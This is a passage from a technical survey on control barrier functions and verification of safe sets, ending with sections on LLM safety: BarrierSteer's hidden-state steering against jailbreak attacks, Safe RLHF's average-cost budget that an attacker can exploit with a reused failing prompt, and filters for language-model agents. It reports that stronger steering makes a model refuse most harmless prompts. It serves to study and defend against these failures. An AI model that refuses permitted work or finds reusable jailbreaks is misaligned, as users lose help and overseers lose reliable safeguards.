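Li, Chen and Dimarogonas illustrate the problem with a system that has the same equations as the cart, but an input limit of 15 and a disturbance of up to 3. At moderate speeds, an extra margin of 7.4 at the edge of the set is achievable within the input limit. With α(h) = h, this margin guarantees that h never falls below about −0.30. An extra margin of 54.6 would raise this bound to −0.04, but it would require an input far above the limit, so the guarantee would not apply.

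They also simulated a car following another that brakes at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s to a standstill. The following car could brake at up to 6 m/s². The most cautious setting, taken from earlier work, produced commands outside the car's acceleration limits, and trimming these commands made the car respond slowly. A less cautious setting, chosen with the limits in mind, kept the commands within them and let the car follow more closely without a collision.

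The method used to choose this setting is meant to guarantee a permitted input in every safe state. Its proof requires a sample within 0.1 of each of those states, which would take millions of samples for gaps up to 60 m and speeds up to 20 m/s for both cars. The test used 2,000, so the proof does not yet apply to this setting, although the simulation supports it.

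## Checking that a claimed safe set is safe

A controller can do well in every simulation and still depend on a safe set that nobody has proved safe. Engineers check such sets with algebra, exhaustive computer searches, or many trials in which they count failures. Proofs give the strongest guarantee but so far work mainly for small systems, while engineers can run trials on systems of any size.

### What a proof has to show

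Suppose a designer claims that the states with b(x) ≥ 0 form a safe set, and supplies a controller that should keep the system there. The claim holds if

- no forbidden state has b(x) ≥ 0,
- every state with b(x) ≥ 0 has a permitted input that keeps the system in the set, and
- the controller on the machine finds such an input every time, and its inputs produce a well-defined motion.

Suppose a rule limits the cart's speed to three times its distance from the wall, so b = 3d − v. If the cart has passed the wall and is still moving forward, b is negative, so the set b ≥ 0 contains no forbidden state. But at 2 m/s and 0.67 m from the wall, the cart would have to brake at 6 m/s² to stay in the set, three times what its brakes can deliver. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at about 1.15 m/s.

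The barrier guarantee applies only if the control input varies smoothly enough, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Kim points out that the input from a quadratic program may not meet it, for example when the solver switches from one active constraint to another or stops within its numerical tolerance. A digital controller also acts only at intervals, so Kim recommends stating whether a safety claim covers continuous time or sampled data.

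### Candidates and circular guarantees

Kim calls b a *candidate* if it is differentiable and the set b(x) ≥ 0 contains only allowed states, so 3d − v is a candidate for the cart. It would become a certificate only with a proof that every state in the set has an input that satisfies the barrier condition within the real braking limit, and no such proof is possible here.

Kim states a deliberately empty theorem to show what goes wrong when authors skip this step. The theorem assumes that some controller keeps the system in a set forever, and concludes that the system stays in the set under that controller. The proof is correct but only repeats the assumption.

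The standard theorem on control barrier functions states that if b is a control barrier function, any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the barrier condition keeps the system safe. This is a substantive result, but it doesn't establish that a given b is a control barrier function. An author who assumes that 3d − v is one can therefore "prove" that the cart never hits the wall while skipping the difficult part, which is justifying that assumption.

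### Robots that are safe when they do nothing

A successful demonstration may also be weak evidence of safety if the system is *passively safe*, Kim's term for a system that stays in the safe set when its input is zero. A common example is a robot arm whose controller sets the speed of each joint directly. If the controller commands zero speed, the arm stops at once, so every collision-free position is safe as long as the obstacles stand still.

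Kim simulated two such systems, a point that sets its own velocity and an arm with three joints, in 100 random trials per setting. Neither system collided, whether the controller used a barrier condition or a naive rule that only kept the next predicted position clear of obstacles. When Kim applied a similar naive rule to a vehicle with limited acceleration, the vehicle collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on its top speed.

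Some papers state a theorem for general systems, choose the distance to an obstacle as the barrier, and test the controller only on a passively safe robot. Such a test can't show whether the barrier accounts for braking, because the robot doesn't need to brake. The five-agent task of Tayal, Singh and colleagues has the same limitation, since the agents could have avoided every collision by standing still.

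Moving obstacles make the problem harder, because a robot that stops may still be hit. In Kim's crowd-navigation study, a robot that set its own velocity had to cross an area with 10 to 20 moving obstacles. Kim trained one policy with an ordinary reward and another with an added penalty for violating a barrier condition, then ran each with and without a safety filter. With 20 obstacles, the collision rates over 500 episodes were:

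| Training reward | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| With barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The penalty's effect of 3.8 percentage points could be due to chance, but the filter's effect on the ordinary policy is too large to be. About one filtered run in ten still ended in a collision. Kim suggests that the constraints for several obstacles can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and that errors arise because the filter acts only every tenth of a second. The filter used a barrier condition, but nobody had shown that there would always be a permitted input that satisfied it.

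### Sum-of-squares proofs

If b and the dynamics are polynomials, algebra can prove an inequality for infinitely many states at once. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. For the cart's maximal safe set, b = d − v²/4, so

d = b + (v/2)².

Wherever b is at least zero, both terms on the right are also at least zero, so the gap d can't be negative. The set therefore contains no forbidden state. Full braking keeps b constant, so the cart can stay in the set.

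More generally, to show that p(x) ≥ 0 wherever b(x) ≥ 0, it is enough to find sums of squares s₀ and s₁ such that

p = s₀ + s₁b.

A computer can search for s₀ and s₁ with *semidefinite programming*, a type of convex optimisation. The search takes more computation as the number of variables grows. For polynomials of degree 6, the program's matrix has 10 rows for two variables and 1,771 rows for twenty. The search can also fail when the inequality is true, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

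*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses sum-of-squares programming to enlarge a known safe set. The algorithm starts from a small backup set and a controller that keeps the system in it. It then searches for a larger set and a second controller that brings the system from there into the backup set within a fixed time. The larger set must contain the backup set and lie inside the constraint set. The system must stay in the larger set on the way, and the second controller must respect the input limits. The algorithm encodes each requirement as a sum-of-squares condition.

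Some of the conditions multiply two unknown polynomials, so the whole problem isn't convex. The algorithm therefore alternates between improving the controller and improving the function that describes the set, keeping the other fixed each time. This generally finds only a local optimum, so a larger safe set may exist.

The method requires polynomial dynamics. If engineers replace a sine with a polynomial approximation, the proof applies to the approximation, and they have to bound the approximation error separately. The filter is also supposed to satisfy a constraint at every moment of the predicted backup trajectory, but Chun and colleagues enforce it at a finite number of moments and assume that these are close enough together.

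### Solvers that look for a counterexample

An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* determines whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Engineers check a barrier by using the solver to search for a counterexample, a state in the claimed set where every permitted input violates the barrier condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the set.

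For the cart, suppose the speed limits have the form b = γd − v and speeds range from 0 to 2 m/s. Under full braking, b changes at the rate 2 − γv. With γ = 1, this rate is never negative, so there is no counterexample. With γ = 3, the solver could return the earlier state of 0.67 m and 2 m/s as a counterexample.

With γ = 2, the state at 1 m and 2 m/s is a counterexample, because b falls below zero there even under full braking. But the cart still stops just at the wall. A counterexample therefore shows that the certificate is invalid, but the controller may be safe for a reason that b doesn't describe.

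Solvers such as Z3 can settle polynomial formulas exactly, given enough time. For formulas with sines or exponentials, engineers can use dReal, which either proves that no counterexample exists or reports that one may exist within a small numerical tolerance. The second answer can be a false alarm, so Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat it as inconclusive in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*.

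### Checking a neural barrier cell by cell

Neural networks can represent safe sets that low-degree polynomials describe badly, but they make the formulas much longer. Even a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has about 4,400 parameters. *Linear bound propagation* encloses the network between linear functions and checks those instead of solving the exact formula.

Suppose a checker has to show that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. If it bounds each term separately, x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the sum is at least −0.7, which is too low to prove the inequality. But x² is never below its tangent at x = 0.5, which is x − 0.25. Substituting the tangent for x² gives a lower bound of 0.05, which proves the inequality. Linear bounds work better here because they account for both terms depending on the same x.

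Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, apply this idea to the barrier condition. They divide the state space into cells, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three, and process each cell as follows:

1. Bound the network b from above and below by linear functions, working through its layers one at a time.
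2. Bound the gradient of b in the same way.
3. Bound the dynamics with a linear approximation and a limit on its error.
4. Combine these into a linear lower bound on ∇b · F + αb for the best permitted input. (Here α is a constant.)
5. Accept the cell if this bound is at least zero, or if b is negative throughout the cell. Cells with forbidden states pass only if b is negative at all of those states.
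6. If the opposite bounds prove a violation somewhere in the cell, report a counterexample. If neither test succeeds, split the cell along its longest edge and start again with the two halves.

A linear function has its lowest value at a corner of the cell, so only the corners need checking. Steps 2 and 4 involve products of two uncertain quantities, which are not linear. If y is at least y₀ and z is at least z₀, then (y − y₀)(z − z₀) can't be negative, and therefore

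yz ≥ y₀z + z₀y − y₀z₀.

The right-hand side is linear in y and z. This inequality and its counterparts for the other limits are called *McCormick relaxations*.

Vertovec and colleagues tested six trained networks on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card, and used dReal for comparison where possible:

| Hidden layers | Cells examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
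| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

All six networks passed. Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the cases where dReal finished. The systems had two to four state variables. The slowest run used three million cells and was presumably the four-variable system, a cart that balances a pole. The number of cells therefore seems to be a more serious limit than the size of the network.

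*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tool for such checks. The tool first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points, which takes little computation. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole region, then splits the region into smaller pieces where the bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

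The barrier condition has to hold only inside the claimed safe set, but the tool accepts only box-shaped regions. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore check, for every state in a box around the set, that either the condition holds or b is negative. The box has to contain the whole set, or the system could leave the box and reach unchecked states.

### Refuting trained barriers

Ren and colleagues use a different method for networks with ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so the boundary of its safe set consists of flat pieces. The set is invariant exactly when the system's velocity does not point outward on any piece, as in Nagumo's condition.

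To find the pieces, the algorithm takes one state inside the set and one outside, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates the boundary. It then moves from each region to its neighbours along the boundary, which finds every piece if the boundary is connected. An optimiser searches each piece for a state where the velocity points outward, and for nonlinear systems dReal then checks that the optimiser didn't miss any such state.

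The earlier method for exactly verifying ReLU barriers also examined combinations of regions that meet at a point. If ten regions meet, there are up to 1,023 combinations, while the new method checks at most the ten regions themselves.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained barriers, all for systems with a fixed controller or none. They verified 17 and refuted seven. The earlier method verified five and gave no answer for the others. Some of the new method's results were:

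| State variables | Hidden layers | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 3.89 | Verified |
| 2 | 96, 96 | 774 | Refuted |
| 3 | 96, 96 | 19,686 | Verified |
| 4 | 24, 24 | 22,571 | Refuted |
| 6 | 20 | 19,842 | Verified |
| 6 | 12, 12 | 31,113 | Refuted |

If the times are in seconds, as seems likely, the last check took more than eight and a half hours for a network with only 24 hidden units. The number of state variables greatly affects the time. Checking a layer of 20 units with six state variables took about 5,000 times as long as checking a layer of 32 units with two.

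Training alone doesn't guarantee a valid barrier, as the seven refuted barriers show. A developer can add the counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the check, which is called *counterexample-guided synthesis*. The candidate becomes a certificate only when a check finds no counterexample.

### What trials can establish

For larger systems, engineers often have to rely on trials. Suppose a system completes a million independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3 in a million, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in a million under the tested conditions. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 carts that each approach a wall 100 times a day would have a collision every three or four days on average.

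Kim notes that robot demonstrations typically consist of 10 to 100 trials. With no failures in 100 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and with none in 10, it is 26%. The trials also have to be independent, so a million time steps from a single run don't count as a million trials.

The same reasoning works when some trials fail. If k of N trials fail, the true failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, where ε satisfies

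Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate is ε. (C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N.)

*Conformal prediction* is a related method that uses the recorded errors of any learned model to give a probabilistic bound on its error in a new run. Suppose an engineer records the model's error in 999 runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new error exceeds all the recorded ones with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. This probability is an average over possible sets of recorded runs. A binomial formula like the one above gives a guarantee for the particular set the engineer recorded.

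Tayal, Singh and colleagues chose the safety threshold for their neural value function in this way, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. The formula above would allow nearly 200 failures in their 300,000 samples and still support the claim that at least 99.9% of accepted states are safe. Their algorithm tries several thresholds on the same samples, which increases the chance that an unsafe threshold passes by luck. But even with 100 thresholds, that chance would be at most 10⁻⁸.

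*Scenario optimisation* uses the samples to choose the design itself. Suppose an engineer samples 300,000 states and sets the network's threshold just strict enough to reject every sampled state from which the controller fails. Because the engineer tuned only one number, the formula with k = 0 still applies. With confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the probability that a new state from the same distribution is both accepted and unsafe is at most 0.008%. Tuning more numbers loosens the bound. In convex problems, tuning m numbers has the same effect on it as m − 1 failures.

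None of these bounds grows with the number of state variables, which is why Tayal, Singh and colleagues could apply theirs to a system with 20. But the bounds apply only to states drawn the same way as the samples. If the samples evenly cover gaps of up to 10 m, only 0.1% of them fall in the last centimetre before the wall. A controller that fails from every state in that centimetre could still pass a 99.9% test, and a cart that parks at the wall starts each new job there. The simulated trials also assume that the model of the dynamics is right.

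### Benchmarks

The thesis *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* presents safe-control-gym, a benchmark suite for comparing methods from control theory and reinforcement learning on the same tasks. It compares learned policies by how well they satisfy constraints, how robust they are and how well they transfer to other conditions. Separate scores are useful because a policy can obey every constraint in the simulator where it was trained but break them when the robot's mass changes.

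*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can find certificates. It contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and 68 of these systems also need a controller. A language model proposes a certificate, and a program tests it at 5,000 sampled states. If no sample violates the conditions, SMT solvers try to prove that the conditions hold for all states, and any counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt.

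With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and GPT-4o solved 17. With the full procedure, which also retrieves solutions to similar problems, they solved 90 and 46. Both models are now well out of date, so current ones would probably do better. A language model's mistakes here don't endanger anyone, because the solver checks every proposal. But if the solver can't handle a formula directly, the procedure may replace parts of it with Taylor approximations, and the proof then covers the original system only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

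Some of the problems are easy. In one two-variable example, the unsafe states are all more than 0.7 from the origin and the system starts closer than that. The certificate is h = 0.5 − x₁² − x₂². The dynamics shrink the distance from the origin to a hundredth of its value in one step, so no trajectory comes near the unsafe states. A success rate of 90% on such a collection doesn't indicate how often the method would work for a robot with tight limits on its actuators.

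### Monitoring during operation

Every proof and trial depends on assumptions that may stop being true once the machine is in use. A *run-time monitor* checks some of them continuously. It can test whether the state is still in the region the proof covers, whether disturbances are within their assumed limits, and whether the solver has found a permitted input.

The solver's status alone cannot show that a claimed safe set is safe. In Kim's simulations of the accelerating vehicle, the naive rule gave the solver the wrong problem, so up to 93% of trials ended in a collision even though Kim recorded none in which the program had no solution.

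A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. Suppose the cart's proof assumes braking of 2 m/s², but the floor is wet and allows only 1.5 m/s². After a tenth of a second of full braking, the speed should have dropped by 0.2 m/s but has dropped by only 0.15 m/s. If each speed reading is accurate to 0.01 m/s, measurement error is too small to explain the difference, so the monitor can raise an alarm.

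If the cart first brakes 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the alarm comes too late, because the cart is already braking as hard as it can and still hits the wall at 1 m/s. A short brake test 3 m from the wall would reveal the problem while there is still room to stop, but it would miss a wet patch that covers only the last metre.

Comparing measured speed and braking with the model's predictions also can't reveal an error in the constraint itself, such as a camera estimate that places the wall too far away.

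## Where constraints come from and whether they say the right thing

A controller can have a proved safe set and still do harm, because the proof covers only what the margin function h describes. If h is the distance between the cart and the wall, a proof that h never becomes negative does not show that the cart will avoid a hand between them. Designers can write h themselves, infer it from the behaviour of experts, or train it on situations that people have labelled as failures.

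### Limits written by engineers

Engineers take many constraints from physical limits, such as the torque a joint can bear, and others from rules of thumb, which often depend on unstated conditions. The rule in the cruise-control example requires a gap in metres of 1.8 times the speed in m/s. Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the car in front stops dead, as in a pile-up. At 10 m/s the rule requires 18 m, and the car needs only 8.3 m to stop. At 30 m/s the rule requires 54 m, but the car needs 75 m. Above about 78 km/h, a controller can therefore obey the rule and still crash. The rule works in ordinary traffic because the car in front also needs room to stop.

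### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

A state that a careful expert visits is presumably allowed, but one the expert avoids may be forbidden, or just low in reward or out of the way. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) treats every state that no expert visited as possibly forbidden, and has to work out which of them the constraint excludes.

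Suppose an expert always parks the cart half a metre from the wall. If the expert's cost function is d², where d is the distance to the wall, parking closer would have lowered the cost, so the learner infers that the constraint h = d − 0.5 forbids it. If the cost function is (d − 0.5)² instead, the expert prefers half a metre, and the recordings are no evidence of a constraint. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the inferred constraint depends on which cost function the learner assumes.

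Inferring the cost as well doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, including one that gives every action the same reward. Many methods therefore assume the reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common procedure. The learner trains a policy to maximise the known reward under its current guess of the constraint, then changes the guess to exclude states that this policy visits and the expert does not. It repeats these steps until the policy behaves like the expert.

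Trying out such policies on a real machine could be dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace these trials with predictions. Their method is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained problem under mild assumptions. For the parked cart with cost d², they are

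2d = λ, λ ≥ 0 and λ(d − 0.5) = 0.

At half a metre, the Lagrange multiplier λ is 1. The cost would still fall if the cart moved closer, so a constraint must be stopping it. If the cost were (d − 0.5)² instead, its slope at half a metre would be zero, and so would λ.

The method works as follows:

1. Train a model of the dynamics on the expert's recorded steps.
2. Train a neural network for h that is non-negative at the expert's states and satisfies the KKT conditions there as closely as possible.
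3. Take short pieces of the recordings, add random changes to the expert's actions, and use the model to predict what would have happened.
4. Keep the changed versions with a higher predicted return than the expert's own actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come.
5. Train h to be negative, on average, along these versions.

Step 5 relies on the argument that any alternative better than the expert's behaviour must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise, the expert could have followed it and then continued safely, so the expert's behaviour would not have been optimal. This argument requires an optimal expert, an exact model and a correct reward. It also shows only that at least one state along the alternative is forbidden, while the training pushes down h along the whole piece.

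In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the inferred forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. This ratio averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. Each method marked the 15% of positions it rated most dangerous, so the test did not measure whether a method can find the right size for the region.

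The next test used five simulated robots with more state variables. A four-legged robot trained with the inferred constraint violated the true one in 15.3 of 1,000 steps, compared with 82.3 for ICSDICE, and earned slightly more reward. Across the five tasks, violations fell by between 35% and 97% but did not reach zero, as a hard constraint requires.

In an easier version, the learner knew the form of the constraint and had to estimate only the position of a boundary from a single demonstration. The true boundary was at −3, and robots had to stay above it. The learner estimated −2.98 for a two-legged robot and −2.05 for the four-legged one. The second estimate would forbid almost a full unit of permitted ground. Zhang and colleagues link this larger error to a demonstration that fit the optimality conditions less well. ICSDICE's estimate for the four-legged robot was −3.99, which would allow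 about a unit of forbidden ground.

### Forbidden states and doomed states

Even a perfect learner may not recover the constraint the expert had in mind. A careful driver never approaches the wall at 2 m/s with half a metre to go, although the cart has not hit anything yet. Safe demonstrations therefore contain neither this state nor a collision, and both look equally forbidden to the learner. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that the inferred forbidden region consists of all states from which failure is unavoidable, if the demonstrations cover every other state. For the cart, the learner finds the maximal safe set, d ≥ v²/4, instead of the expert's constraint, d ≥ 0.

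They checked this with two simulated cars and about 200 navigation tasks around a round obstacle. The inferred regions resembled the doomed states computed on a grid. For the more agile car, the doomed region was hardly larger than the obstacle, which may explain why the difference between the two is easy to overlook in tests with agile robots.

The difference matters when engineers reuse the constraint on another machine. A cart that can brake at 4 m/s² needs only half a metre to stop from 2 m/s, but the inferred constraint makes it keep a full metre. A metre is too little for a cart that can brake at only 1.5 m/s². Engineers can avoid a collision by treating the inferred region as forbidden and computing a new safe set for the weaker brakes. This doesn't reduce the weaker cart's performance, because weaker brakes can't prevent a collision from any state where the stronger brakes couldn't.

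Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid. The constraint would then allow states where failure is inevitable only for a cart with weak brakes.

### Hazards that are easier to see than to describe

A person can see at once that a bag has spilled or torn, but it would be very hard to write a formula for this in terms of joint angles. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) computes safe sets for such hazards from camera images. Its method starts by training a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers (the *latent state*) and predicts how this list changes after an action. People label which images show failures, and a second network learns a margin function from the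 labels. A third network then learns the safety value function from futures that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to cause further accidents. The resulting *latent safety filter* switches to the safest known action when the value gets too low.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a sequence that ended badly, the margin function was negative only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function had already detected at step 14 that they were going to fall. The filter was then tested against a standard alternative that estimates the risk of a violation and intervenes above a threshold, with 50 runs each:

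| Controller | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not lifted, nothing fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk threshold of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk threshold of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter it spilled in four, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. A good controller lost one sweet in 15 lifts, with or without the filter.

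The learned safe set was less reliable for unfamiliar objects. It prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but not from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the bags as similar, but the world model had never learned how the stiffer ones move. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns more generally that a world model can make false predictions in situations poorly covered by its training data, and that the filter then relies on them.

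Gaps in the data can also make the filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a simulated car on data with no right turns, the filter treated a collision as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could have prevented it. The method also needs examples of failure. Spilling 150 bags of sweets to collect them is cheap, but for hazards that injure people, engineers would have to rely on simulation or staged accidents.

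### Harmlessness as a budget for language models

Developers of language models also specify safety alongside performance. One early method was Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Josef Dai and colleagues presented in 2024. People judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learned a cost from the harmlessness judgements. The language model then learned to maximise the reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier that rose and fell during training.

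Separate judgements let developers change the balance between the two goals without collecting new labels. But the budget limits only the average cost over prompts. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, so many very harmless answers can offset a harmful one. The average can also stay within budget despite rare failures, and an attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure can use it repeatedly.

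Later work added safeguards that act while the model is running. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains barrier functions on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of one). The labels apply to whole answers, so every token of a harmful answer counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening word. When the hidden state crosses the learned boundary, the method makes the smallest change to it that satisfies the barrier condition.

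With Ministral-8B, the average success rate across nine known types of attack fell from 51% to 0.8%. An attack that adapted to the defence succeeded 20% of the time, down from 74%. With Gemma-2-9B, the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time, down from 70%.

Caution had a cost here too. Outside the learned set, a larger α in the barrier condition demands a faster return and therefore a stronger correction. The table shows its effect on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B:

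| Setting | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
| α = 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% | 13% |
| α = 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| α = 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% | 7% |

Even the mildest of these settings halved the mathematics score. Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition under a local approximation of how the hidden state moves. The proof is useful only if the learned barrier matches what people mean by "harmful", and it gives no worst-case guarantee about the text.

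### Safety filters for conversations

In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac propose applying the theory of safety filters to dialogue. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that looks ahead would change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

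The state in this proposal is the model's internal representation of the conversation. The person takes the place of the disturbance, and the filter prepares for the worst behaviour within assumed bounds. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish between people's values, which belong in the objective, and their critical needs, which become hard constraints. These needs could come from four sources:

- rules that society agrees on and developers write down,
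- common sense that a model has picked up from its training data,
- direct feedback, such as a user reporting a severe allergy,
- needs that the system infers from a user's behaviour.

There is anecdotal evidence for the second source. When GPT-4 was shown a conversation in which a chatbot helped a child make popcorn, it pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe.

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem states that the filtered system stays out of the failure set inferred by the model, provided the monitor is accurate and people behave as assumed. The theorem does not cover harms that the model fails to detect. They give the example of a chatbot that insults a user without detecting the effect. They expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, and warn that others could use the same methods to manipulate users.

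In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested safety filters on language-model agents. They trained a small language model to recognise when failure was becoming unavoidable and to choose a recovery action. Working from a written description of a simulated road, the model steered a car past obstacles and reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a controller with direct access to the car's true position.

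When the small model served as a filter for other language models, it led to more safe arrivals than a monitor that could only stop the agent. Adding a recovery policy to that monitor helped little, because the monitor checked only the next step and raised the alarm too late. But the learned filter detected only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail.

In a shopping task, an agent could remove at most five items from a basket to bring it below a $50 budget. The trained model succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, up from five before training. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training.

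In a third task, the filter could only advise a simulated driver. Collisions and other failures fell from 55% to 25% of runs with an ordinary driver, but only from 68% to 57% with one who listened only to urgent warnings. The filter received the correct steering action in advance, so this part of the test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

### How far the analogy goes

These tests support the view that the mathematics carries over. The safety value function does not require a state made of positions and speeds, and a filter can learn from text. Refusing to answer is a poor fallback for an agent in the middle of a task, which is an argument for planning a recovery. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes today's content classifiers as rough safe sets without the means to keep a conversation safe from one turn to the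 next. Some researchers are working on this gap. The comparison in *TRACE* (2026), for example, includes a learned barrier that filters each turn based on the dialogue so far.

But the tests by Pandya and colleagues had a simulator and a margin that could be written in one line, such as the distance to an obstacle or the budget minus the total price. An open conversation has neither. Its text omits part of the state, such as what the bowl is made of if nobody mentions it. The dynamics include a person's reactions, which nobody can bound as confidently as a brake's strength. If the filter has to allow for a user who ignores every warning, there may be no safe answer. Bajcsy and Fisac would let designers exclude knowingly reckless behaviour, but the guarantee then depends on the system's estimate of what the user knows.

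People also disagree about what belongs in the failure set. Nearly everyone would agree that a car has crashed, but two reasonable reviewers may judge the same medical or political answer differently. A barrier learned from their judgments therefore depends on who the reviewers are and what instructions they received. Where a harm has a measurable outcome, such as an overdrawn account, designers can avoid much of this disagreement by constraining the outcome instead of the wording.

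### Validating the constraint

Validating that h matches what people want to prevent requires human judgement. Reviewers can start by listing possible harms, then identify which part of the constraint covers each one and which measurement would reveal it. For example, gap and speed can't reveal a hand between the cart and the wall, because a cart 10 cm from the wall has the same state whether or not a hand is there. The designer can add a sensor, or require a gap of half a metre and accept that the cart can no longer park closer.

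The exact definition of failure also matters when reviewing a constraint. In Nakamura and colleagues' simulation, a block counts as fallen when it leans to within one radian (57°) of the ground. A block that chips but stays upright does not count as a failure, which would be a problem if the objects were fragile, such as glasses.

A counterexample can show that a constraint is too loose, because people object to a state with h ≥ 0, or too strict, because they see no harm in a state with h < 0. Software can look for useful cases near the boundary or where two plausible constraints classify a state differently. For the parked cart, h = d and h = d − 0.5 differ only for gaps of less than half a metre, so one question about a 30 cm gap is more informative than a hundred recordings of the cart further away. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) applies the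 same principle to demonstrations, choosing them actively because existing methods may need many.

Incident data can reveal harms that no reviewer thought of. Engineers can replay records of accidents and near misses to check whether h became negative and whether the safe set would have required action early enough. If h detects all 20 recorded accidents, the 95% upper bound on the share of accidents it misses is still 14%, assuming future accidents resemble the recorded ones. A constraint that forbids everything would also detect every accident, so engineers need to replay uneventful runs too and count the false alarms. The records also omit harms that nobody noticed or reported.

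When an incident reveals a gap in the constraint, engineers have to do more than change h, because the old safe set and its proof no longer apply. Nakamura and colleagues' filter needs a new value function for every additional constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training one filter for many constraints, so that a user can specify a new one with an image while the robot is in use. If the image shows a spill on a tablecloth, the filter might respond to the tablecloth instead of the spill, so engineers still have to test the new constraint on other scenes.
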